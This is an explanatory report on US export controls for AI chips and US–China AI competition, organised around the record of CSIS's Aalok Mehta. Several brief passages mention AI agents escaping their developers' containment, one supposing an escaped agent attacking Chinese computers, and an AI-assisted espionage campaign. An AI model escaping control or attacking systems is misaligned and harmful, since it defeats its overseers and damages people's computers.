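# Aalok Mehta's views on AI chip export controls and US–China competition

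## Aalok Mehta's record and how US chip controls work

Aalok Mehta directs the Wadhwani AI Center, the AI policy center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington. Mehta wants AI policy to serve American national interests and spread the technology's benefits widely, and has argued that targeting state AI laws undermines US technology leadership. Non-exhaustive searches for Mehta's name with chips or exports found no statement by Mehta for or against export controls on AI chips.

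An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. Since 2022 the United States has applied such rules to AI chips, the processors built to train and run AI models, chiefly to limit what China can buy. The policy remains unsettled. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of controls on chips and compute, the computing capacity available for AI.

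### Mehta's career and published record

Mehta's CSIS biography lists government jobs at two White House offices (the National Economic Council and the Office of Management and Budget), the Federal Communications Commission, and the House of Representatives, where Mehta was a senior appropriations staffer overseeing technology, cybersecurity and financial regulators. Mehta then led US policy at OpenAI during the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2, and later led responsible AI policy at Google. The part of Mehta's record most closely related to chips is a doctoral dissertation on US–China competition in AI.

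CSIS (2025) announced Mehta's appointment on 4 November 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into three groups for access to AI chips. The government issued it in January 2025 and rescinded it in May, before the appointment was announced, so other people wrote the CSIS commentary on it from those months, including Barath Harithas (2025), who wrote the February commentary.

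The announcement of Mehta's appointment does not show whether he favours strict or loose chip controls, because the views in it are compatible with either. CSIS describes the centre's agenda as a plan to compete across the "full AI stack" (the layers of an AI system, from chips and data centres to models and applications). Navin Girishankar, who heads the department that houses the centre, calls AI the backbone of American economic and national power. Mehta's own statement called AI "the defining technology of our era" and said policymakers need concrete tools to ensure responsible development and broad adoption.

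Signed writing is the best evidence of Mehta's views. The earliest piece listed on CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page is the commentary on state AI laws, dated 12 December 2025. CSIS also lists a commentary of 24 August 2026 on how the government should respond when AI agents escape containment, one of 17 September on the industry's talk of "pacing the frontier", and a report of 21 September with Christopher Collins on AI global governance and the US–China summit. None of the titles mentions chips. Mehta and Collins both signed the report, so its conclusions can be attributed to either of them, but it doesn't show which of them first held a given view. CSIS also lists a commentary on the September summit under Mehta's name, but the byline is "CSIS Scholars", so only passages credited to Mehta individually are evidence of Mehta's views.

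Panels and broadcasts record a speaker's own words, but people usually speak less precisely than they write. Mehta joined Girishankar, Lauryn Williams and James Lewis on 20 May 2026 for CSIS's *EST Rapid Roundup* (2026), a half-hour discussion of technology competition after that month's meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The event notice lists the topics, including China's role as an innovation hub and possible AI guardrails, but doesn't show what Mehta said about them.

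Views are most easily misattributed to Mehta from CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast*. Gregory C. Allen, its founding host, announced his departure from CSIS in the episode of 16 April 2026, and Mehta first appeared as host on 28 May. The series description now names Mehta for the whole run, so older episodes can look like his. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, CSIS credits Allen with the 6 January 2026 episode on "export control mythbusting", which featured Chris McGuire as guest. The 24 March episode, on a chip-smuggling indictment and Nvidia's permission to sell its H200 chip to China, also predates Mehta's time as host, though its description refers to the speakers only as "we". Even in later episodes, a question Mehta asks a guest is not a statement of his own position.

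Press quotations are the weakest evidence of Mehta's views, because a reporter picks the sentence and an editor writes the headline. The *Los Angeles Times* cited him on 11 May 2026 in an article about US–China talks on AI. The citation shows that he commented, but only his quoted words would be evidence of what he thinks.

### From compute to a licence

The case for controlling chips begins with how developers train large AI models. No single chip can do all the calculations in a useful time, so developers link thousands of chips and divide the work among them. Training speed therefore depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast the chips exchange results. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing said Chinese firms are not very good at making such chips themselves, and this weakness gives Washington its leverage.

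Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi write in CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* that restricting chips restricts compute, and so limits China's ability to train the most advanced models independently. In Senate testimony of December 2025, published by CSIS as *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen called the disparity in computing resources almost certainly the largest single advantage the United States has over China. He cited Wang Qi, a vice-president at the Chinese company Tencent's cloud unit, who in May 2025 named limited computing resources as the most severe problem. Such a complaint from a Chinese buyer is decent evidence that the shortage is real, but it doesn't show how much the shortage slows the development of Chinese models, since better engineering can get more out of the same chips.

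The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the chip controls. It was little known before 2022. *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, The Wire China's interview with the official who ran BIS under President Biden, describes the bureau in its introduction as having become one of the chief regulators of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

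BIS can control a sale by who is buying or by what is for sale. It controls buyers through the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and people whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them specified items. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the first Trump administration relied mostly on this method, adding firms such as Huawei. One weakness is that a listing covers only the named company and named subsidiaries. After Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor resumed buying US technology.

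Control by item avoids that problem, but BIS must describe the product exactly enough for an exporter to tell whether the rule covers it. For AI chips, it picks measurable properties, sets a threshold for each, and adds these to the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter whose chip meets the description needs a licence before shipping it to a destination the rule covers. A chip below the threshold doesn't need one unless the buyer or the intended use triggers another restriction.

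Exporters apply to BIS for a licence to make a particular sale. The regulations usually set a presumption of approval or denial. Officials grant the licence under a presumption of approval unless they find a reason to refuse, and will probably refuse it under a presumption of denial. For other sales, BIS has wide discretion to decide case by case. It can also pre-approve a trusted customer as a "validated end user", who may then receive listed goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

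A licence requirement still allows the exports that BIS approves. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, both on the Entity List. Officials can also attach conditions. A January 2026 rule, the subject of IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, caps the volume of H200-class sales to China at half of sales to US industry. Conditions that involve payment are legally more awkward. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, although a federal statute bars BIS from collecting fees for considering or issuing licences.

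Exporters still have duties after completing the paperwork, but the controls weaken once a product is sold. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that a customer may be a front or may pass the goods on, and expects companies to investigate them. But a company's liability depends on what it knew, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this standard limits companies' responsibility for how their products are ultimately used. BIS has also had trouble inspecting licensed users inside China.

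### October 2022, the A800 and the H800

BIS acted privately before it published any rule. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts that in August 2022 Biden officials told Nvidia it would need licences for two flagship chips, the A100 and the newer H100. They wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire H100s. A former official said that China's military exercises around Taiwan that month, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit, created an "enabling environment", but that the work was already well under way and the controls were not a direct response.

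The public rule followed in October and covered advanced chips, computer systems containing them, and chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. BIS deliberately made the rule broad, since China could have bought the equipment and made its own chips if the controls had covered only finished ones. Allen writes in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that the first strategic aim was to choke off China's access to the future of AI and high-performance computing.

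The BIS rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds, which Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher give in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The first was a total processing performance of 4,800, a measure that combines the number of operations a chip performs each second with the bit length of the numbers it works on. The second was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, which is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips.

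Nvidia's A100, for example, needed a licence because it met both thresholds. According to Nvidia's published specification, it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the performance threshold. The chip's interconnect ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the interconnect threshold.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's calculating power but cut the interconnect to 400 gigabytes per second. The chip still scored above 4,800, but its interconnect was now below the rule's second threshold. The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could legally sell the A800 to China without a licence. Nvidia made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800, which it could also legally sell there. Harithas and Schumacher put the H800's interconnect at 300 gigabytes per second and the Congressional Research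 Service puts it at 400, both well under the limit.

China lost less by getting the slower version than BIS had intended. A slower interconnect makes a large cluster less efficient, since chips wait longer for each other's results, but a buyer can compensate with more chips or better software. CSIS (2025), in a paper published before Mehta arrived, quotes BIS's assessment that the modified chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Harithas and Schumacher add that interconnect speed was a poor thing to regulate because a manufacturer could understate it or let customers adjust it after purchase.

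BIS rewrote the test in October 2023.

| Property | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 4,800 | 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance density |
| Interconnect speed | 600 gigabytes per second | Dropped |
| Performance density | No test | Added |
| Design for data centres | No test | Added |

With the interconnect test gone, the A800's reduced speed no longer exempted it. Its score of 4,992 was enough by itself to trigger the controls, and both modified chips now needed licences. Harithas and Schumacher describe the change in processing performance as a cut from 4,800 to 1,600. This simplifies the rule, since the lower figure applied only to chips that also had high performance density, meaning the processing score divided by the area of the chip. The density test keeps designers from avoiding the controls by making smaller chips, which customers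 could buy in greater numbers. If halving a chip's area also halves its score, the smaller chip may fall below 4,800, but its density is unchanged.

BIS also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to hinder diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers not allowed to have them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned companies against redesigning a chip around the new limits to enable AI work: "I'm going to control it the very next day."

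In practice, the second rule came about a year after the first, and Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 for much of that time. Some delay is unavoidable because rules take time to draft, and drafting one gives buyers a reason to stock up. The Congressional Research Service also notes that terms set by China's competition regulator in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

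Nvidia continued to redesign its chips, and in November 2023 it announced the H20, a modified H100 suited to running trained models. The H20 had fewer processing cores, which reduced the performance BIS measured, but it kept fast, high-bandwidth memory, which BIS did not measure. Memory speed matters because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. Harithas and Schumacher estimate that modern high-bandwidth memory increased that speed more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes to 3.35 terabytes per second. BIS restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and in April 2025 it required Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell the H20 there.

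## Who may buy or use American AI chips

The H20 restriction of April 2025 affected buyers in China. BIS had already written a rule for almost every other country, and the Trump administration was about to withdraw it.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It set three levels of access to AI chips.

| Group | Examples | Limit |
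|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Japan, Taiwan, United Kingdom | No national cap |
| Most other countries | India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates | Total processing performance of 790 million per country through 2027 |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia | Presumption of denial |

An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the cap of 790 million allowed about 50,000 of them. Sales could exceed the cap in three ways. A buyer's orders did not count towards it if they totaled less than about 1,700 H100s a year. A company that met BIS's security standards could apply for its own allowance, which rose to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could get a broader approval if they kept at least half their AI computing power at home and put no more than 7 percent in any one country of the middle group.

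The Biden administration wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries, and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The main objection was that the cap also restricted friendly governments. A country that could not buy enough from Nvidia might turn to Huawei and then stay with it. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, complained in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (5 May 2025) that the controls had expanded "to an almost comical extent". On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the framework and said it had relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status.

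The limits never applied, so nobody can say how many buyers they would have driven to China. Huawei probably could not have supplied many of them at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China.

On the day the framework came out, Allen, not Mehta, explained it for CSIS in the podcast episode *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

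### Chip deals with the Gulf states

Instead of a general cap, the Trump administration negotiated with governments one at a time. Trump toured the Gulf in the week of the rescission. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, agreed to buy a first batch of 18,000 Blackwell chips. The United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. One year of these imports would be ten times the framework's basic cap for the whole period to 2027.

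Exports to both countries still needed licences, because BIS had included them when it extended its restrictions in October 2023. The Commerce Department did not approve purchases by G42 and Humain until November 2025, when it allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top-end Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. That is a lot of computing power, but far less than the figures in the May headlines.

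The administration reasoned that the Gulf states have money and cheap energy and will build data centres with or without American technology, so it is better for them to use the American AI stack. Critics worry that China could gain access to the chips. G42 used to do business with Huawei and removed Chinese equipment only under American pressure. A Chinese company could also use the chips over a network while they stayed in Abu Dhabi. Letting American companies run most of the data centres reduces this risk, because Washington can punish them if they break the rules, but it does less to reduce the risk from chips that G42 and Humain own.

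Mehta's July 2026 podcast episodes included one on Canada's approach to AI sovereignty and one on Japan's. None of the episode titles CSIS lists from 9 July to 3 September mentions the Gulf deals.

### The H20 and H200 in China

For about three months, until the administration reversed course in July 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. It shipped none to Chinese customers in the quarter it reported that August, according to Fortune (2025), and left H20 sales to China out of its next forecast. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese regulators steered state-backed buyers away from the H20 in August, and that many cancelled their contracts.

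On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Blackwell chips stayed off limits. In January 2026 BIS put the decision into effect by reviewing license applications for chips of this class case by case, instead of presuming denial. A chip qualifies if its processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, with a processing performance of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second.

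The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and the buyer must have procedures for keeping military users out. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they go to China. Because chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for this testing, the government can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff and avoid the law against charging for export licences.

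Even with the rule's cap on volume at half of US sales, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated that China could acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, including a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The total could reach 2.3 million if the administration licensed every chip the rule newly allows.

The administration hoped that Chinese companies would keep using American chips if they could buy good ones. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Tang and Tran (2026) found little sign of this. They think the sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but would not change China's drive to build its own AI stack.

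The best argument against the sales is that they could give China a large amount of computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then on sale in China, and enough less powerful chips together make a world-class data centre. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as xAI's Colossus 2, one of the largest American clusters, had in March 2026. It also argues that sellers cannot separate Chinese commercial customers from the military, so the promise to exclude military users is worth little.

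The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American lead in computing power, leaving the United States with between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much as China. The range is wide because the result depends on Chinese demand and on how many developers adopt FP4, a very compact number format that Blackwell chips support directly and the H200 does not.

All these figures describe what China could buy, but Beijing has not let its companies buy much. Allen covered Beijing's decision to block imports in a podcast episode, *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach describe a Chinese debate over whether to take the chips to speed up AI development or refuse them to protect domestic suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that regulators also considered a compromise in which a company might have to show it was investing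 in Chinese processors before importing H200s.

In May 2026 the Atlantic Council noted reports that Washington had approved about ten Chinese technology companies as buyers. The same month, Williams and Badgi wrote for CSIS that no H200s had reportedly shipped. Some H200s have reached China anyway. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) describes a Chinese university with deep military ties, on a US trade blacklist since 2001, that bought them through a local supplier.

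A search for Mehta's name with the H200 found no statement by him. Allen argued against the H200 sales in *White House Greenlights H200 Exports, DOE Unveils Genesis Mission*, a podcast episode that CSIS credits to Mande.

### Smuggling, Megaspeed and remote access

Chinese companies have had two ways around the controls. They could smuggle chips into China, or they could rent chips located abroad. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

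Nvidia long played down smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Part of the company's argument was that its systems are too large to smuggle easily. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling Nvidia chips into China, a case the CSIS podcast covered in March 2026.

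Three times in 2026, Trump approved a crackdown on companies suspected of passing chips to China, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not carried it out, AI Policy Daily reported on 12 November.

Renting is simpler. A Chinese developer signs a contract with a data centre in, say, Malaysia, sends its code and data over the network, and gets back a trained model, without any chip entering China. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the US government did not treat sales of cloud computing power as exports for nearly twenty years. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* finds that the chip controls did not clearly cover rented compute. The bill of that name would settle the question by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House has passed it, but IAPS thinks the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

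IST calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy chips directly. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. Parekh comments that the US government had largely chosen this system, and for good reasons.

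Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best-known case. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion, but that does not rule out remote access, in which Chinese customers use chips that stay where the buyer said they would be. A photo caption in McQue's NPR report (2026), *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes Megaspeed as suspected of selling such access.

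BIS announced a rule on 16 November 2026 to restrict the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect three days later and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply a significant amount of that power to such companies. Parekh says it applies to data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. If the firm's description is right, BIS has tied the licence to the chips, which it has long had the power to control, so it does not have to argue that renting out a computer is an export.

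Critics reply that if American cloud companies turn Chinese customers away, those customers will go to other providers, an argument set out by the technology site Gear Live. The argument is stronger against checks on American cloud companies than against a rule about chips, since a foreign provider that wants Nvidia hardware would need the licence too. Customers could still move to countries outside the rule or to providers with other chips.

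Enforcement looks like the bigger weakness. A data centre can rent to a shell company whose real owner is Chinese, or split one large customer's business into several small contracts so that none looks significant. CFR's *The Spillover* says the rule closes some of the gaps but leaves questions about enforcement open. There are also doubts about who drafted the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a CFR fellow: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS has to implement the rule even if another part of the government wrote it.

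A search for Mehta's name with "remote access" found no statement by him. CSIS published a commentary on the rule on 18 November, *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026). Its summary mentions "CSIS experts", but Kevin Kurland is the only listed author, so it is not evidence of Mehta's opinion. Mehta co-wrote a piece with Koren and Kurland about a different export control, *The Department of Commerce Restricted Access to Anthropic's Latest Models*, but it concerns access to AI models and does not establish his view on who should get chips.

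### One order under four rules

Suppose three buyers each want 10,000 H200s: a company in China, a data centre in the Emirates, and a Malaysian-owned data centre that plans to rent the chips to a Chinese company. Each order has a total processing performance of about 158 million, a fifth of the framework's national cap.

| Rule | Company in China | Data centre in the Emirates | Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant |
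|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of approval | No licence |
| AI Diffusion Framework, had it taken effect | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, uses a fifth of the cap | Licence, uses a fifth of the cap |
| January 2026 | Licence, case by case | Licence, as in 2023 | No licence |
| November 2026 | Licence, case by case | Licence, as in 2023 | Licence |

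The treatment of the Malaysian order changes most. Under the 2023 rule, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent the same ones in Malaysia. The framework would have made the data centre apply for a licence, so BIS could have asked about its customers, but the rescission removed that check. The January 2026 rule then made buying legal but unattractive, because a buyer in China had to accept an American laboratory test, a price that reflected the 25 percent charge, and the risk that Beijing would refuse the import, while a company renting in Malaysia faced none of these. Only the November rule applied a licence requirement to both buying and renting.

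### The compute lead and the lost sales

All these decisions depend on whether the controls do more harm to China or to American companies. Allen has argued at length that China is hurt more, while Nvidia has argued that American companies are.

Allen told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in December 2025 that the controls had preserved the American lead in compute. Without them, Allen said, it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. This is plausible, though impossible to check, because China can build power plants and data centres quickly and has had more trouble getting chips. Allen also cited Wang Qi, the Tencent executive, who expected tighter controls to widen the gap between the two countries "in the short term".

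Huang's longer-term argument is that when American companies leave the Chinese market, their customers buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. In an interview carried by TechCentral (2025), Huang said Chinese competitors had "evolved" and called Huawei "quite formidable". Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of sales in that quarter. ITIF accepts that the government should keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military, but calls shutting American companies out of the whole market "a cure worse than the disease".

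Nvidia has kept growing despite losing sales in China. Fortune reports that its revenue rose 56 percent to $46.7 billion and its profit rose 59 percent in the quarter when it shipped no H20s to Chinese customers. The company still has good reason to want the Chinese market back, which Huang put at $50 billion. How much the United States loses depends partly on supply. IFP points out that the H200 and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory and packaging capacity. When that capacity is short, making a chip for China can mean making one fewer for an American or allied customer, which Nvidia could have sold anyway.

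The claim about Chinese substitutes is harder to judge. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. CFR adds that, according to Huawei's own plans in late 2025, its 2026 chips would perform worse than its best existing ones. The controls have surely given Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. But Beijing pushed them to do so even when Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell them the H20 and H200, so lifting the controls might not have won Nvidia much of the market back.

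Allen's case also has a weak point, because a lead in chips does not guarantee an equal lead in models. Williams and Badgi put the American lead in frontier models at months rather than years. The lead may be this small because Chinese companies need less compute than the controls' designers assumed. It may also be because they were renting compute in Malaysia, in which case the November rule should slow them down.

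## Chip controls within a wider US strategy toward China

Charles Wessner, who has written on semiconductor policy for CSIS, argues that chip controls can give the United States time but cannot secure its leadership. The short American lead in frontier models strengthens this argument. If the lead is only months, much depends on what the United States does while China is short of chips, such as building data centres, protecting its models and getting people to use them.

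The United States can also lose that time quickly through distillation, in which a Chinese company that lacks the chips to develop a frontier model independently trains its own model on the answers of an American one. Williams and Badgi of CSIS write that three major American developers have reported distillation attacks. Chip controls are a weak defence against this, because the American company has already done the most expensive training on its own chips.

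Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, thinks this is a reason to tighten the controls. According to Fudan University, Anthropic argued in May 2026 that advanced chips were still essential for training frontier models and warned that Chinese labs could narrow the gap to a few months by combining distillation with overseas compute and loopholes in the controls. Wessner's point holds even if Washington closes the loopholes, since the United States would still have to use the extra time well.

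Mehta wrote his dissertation at the University of Southern California on US–China competition, but it did not appear in one search. He describes some of what he thinks the United States needs in a later commentary on state AI laws.

### Getting Americans to use AI

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It created a task force to challenge state laws and took steps to withhold federal money, including broadband grants, from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Mehta replied the next day in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. The commentary deals not with chips, which it does not mention, but with two other things he thinks the country needs: a public willing to use AI and a national policy that other governments can take seriously.

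Mehta traced the order to "AI accelerationists" in the administration, who believe that removing obstacles to development is perhaps the most important way to outcompete China. He had some sympathy for them, since state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and more than 100 became law. Companies already struggle with differing state laws on privacy and data breaches, and small businesses suffer most. But Mehta saw little evidence that state AI laws had slowed development so far, and he thought many of them dealt with real harms. Congress had twice declined to block such laws, the first time by a vote of 99 to 1.

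He worried that the order would make Americans more suspicious of AI and slower to adopt it, while China was investing heavily in adoption with promising results. He cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9 percent wanted the government to put speed first.

The survey is good evidence that Americans want rules, but it doesn't show that they would use AI less without them, and Mehta gives no figures for that part of his argument. People often keep using products they distrust, such as social media. His argument is more convincing for schools, hospitals and public agencies, whose managers have to justify their purchases to the public.

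Chip controls also affect adoption, because companies need chips to run models as well as to train them. A shortage of compute should limit how many people in China can use AI at once. If China is making good progress anyway, as Mehta believes, the controls cannot be holding adoption back much, and the United States will have to compete by putting its own AI to better use.

Mehta wants a federal law that overrides state laws, but he objects to overriding them before Congress has passed a replacement. He advised the administration to wait, then draft a law based on what the states had learned and on practices already gaining acceptance. His examples of these practices were model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits, and scaling frameworks, in which they commit to stronger safeguards as models become more capable.

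This advice depends on Congress acting, and Mehta notes that Congress has been working on a comprehensive privacy law for more than 20 years. If an AI law takes that long, companies will face the fragmentation he expects to become a bigger problem. He was probably right that they could manage it at the end of 2025, but each new state law makes waiting harder on them.

Mehta mentions data centres only briefly in the commentary. The administration said it would not try to override state laws on data centres or children's safety, and Mehta took this as a sign that it knew how strongly voters felt. Local opposition matters to the competition with China because a company can't use its chips until some community lets it build a data centre. Mehta returned to the subject in an October 2026 podcast episode with Jasmine Sun about the backlash against data centres.

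Mehta has studied workforce policy, though it is not part of the commentary's argument about China. According to his CSIS biography, he travelled to India and Sweden on a 2023 Eisenhower fellowship to see how social safety nets can help people whose jobs technology is changing.

### Common rules abroad

Mehta also argued that the order would weaken the United States in negotiations over AI rules. If every country regulates AI differently, American companies will find it harder to innovate and enter new markets, so Washington has good reason to want common rules. But Mehta thinks it cannot credibly ask other governments to adopt them until it has its own positive policy, backed by legislation.

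China is already offering an alternative. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build separate institutions for governing AI. The United Nations also has an AI forum, which will meet in New York in May 2027. These efforts support Mehta's warning, because a government that proposes no rules has less influence over which rules others adopt.

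But American law may matter less to other governments than Mehta suggests. The European Union delayed the high-risk obligations in its AI Act by 16 months even though Congress had not passed the kind of national framework he wants. Governments sometimes loosen their rules for their own reasons, and companies benefit whether or not the United States asked for the change.

Mehta returned to the global governance of AI before President Xi's visit to Washington. CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) lists his 21 September report with Christopher Collins, *The State of AI Global Governance*, but doesn't show what they wanted the presidents to agree on. The report itself is the place to look for Mehta's expectations, and any part he wrote of CSIS's *Takeaways from the Trump-Xi White House Summit* (2026), published a week later, would contain his conclusions.

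### Talking while competing

The US and Chinese governments have a reason to talk even while they compete. Williams and Badgi point out that each government wants the best commercial models but also faces security threats from them that it may not be able to manage. The US can refuse to sell China chips and still warn it if an AI agent escapes its developer's control and starts attacking Chinese computers. The warning wouldn't have to reveal how the model works.

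Mutual distrust is the harder problem. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers linked to China had used AI to run a largely autonomous espionage campaign against 30 organisations, and had broken into several. Beijing is suspicious too. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions an article in Chinese state media claiming that the United States had confused AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Chip controls make that claim easy for Chinese readers to believe, whatever Washington's motives.

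Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that earlier talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated disputes. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thought the next attempt could go better. He wrote this on 13 May, as Trump was about to meet Xi in Beijing. Two days earlier, the *Los Angeles Times* had cited Mehta in an article headlined "Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk".

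### What the presidents agreed

The Beijing summit produced little more than a promise to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "two AI superpowers" would begin talks and establish a protocol, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. China announced an AI dialogue but gave no date, and Washington had not issued a matching statement when Williams and Badgi wrote on 20 May. Trump's comments after the summit suggested that the two sides had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards.

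US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they had not discussed chip export controls, although Nvidia's Huang had joined the delegation at the last minute. Trump had already announced the H200 sales in December, so Nvidia did not need a summit agreement for those.

Greer's statement doesn't rule out a less direct bargain. In CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), Edgard Kagan and Bonny Lin write that Beijing was trying to head off new American tariffs and export controls. Washington could give Beijing some of this without discussing it, by not issuing the next rule. It had similarly held back in December 2025, when the administration paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. Williams and Badgi report that officials feared the sanctions would damage a trade deal. China can also apply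 pressure by restricting rare earth exports.

Searches found no statement by Mehta on whether Washington should loosen chip controls in exchange for a safety agreement. Such an exchange would be risky for the United States because it could not get the chips back once Nvidia had shipped them, while Beijing could leave the talks at any time.

A week before Xi visited the White House on 24 September, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that hopes for any global approach to AI safety depended on the US and China, and that each saw the other as the problem. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the visit formally launched the AI dialogue but left the dispute over technology competition unresolved.

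Some critics thought this was far too little. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, warned that people may remember the summit as a "fatal blunder", when both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. David Sacks, an Asia specialist and not the technology investor of the same name, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (2026) that the presidents had made no headway on regulating AI. He said the only clear winner was Zoo Atlanta, which is getting two pandas, though he added that the meeting was not necessarily a complete failure.

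The critics are right that starting a dialogue does not make any model safer, but the two governments did keep working on it. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), a notice for a discussion on 23 November, described them as moving forward with formal talks and an emergency channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help officials find out quickly whether an attack by an AI agent was deliberate. Mehta's August commentary on escaped agents dealt with a closely related problem.

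The dialogue has not stopped Washington from tightening the controls either. BIS announced its remote access rule on 16 November, less than two months after Xi's visit. If Beijing continues the safety talks despite the rule, that will be better evidence that the talks and chip controls can coexist than anything the presidents said at either summit.
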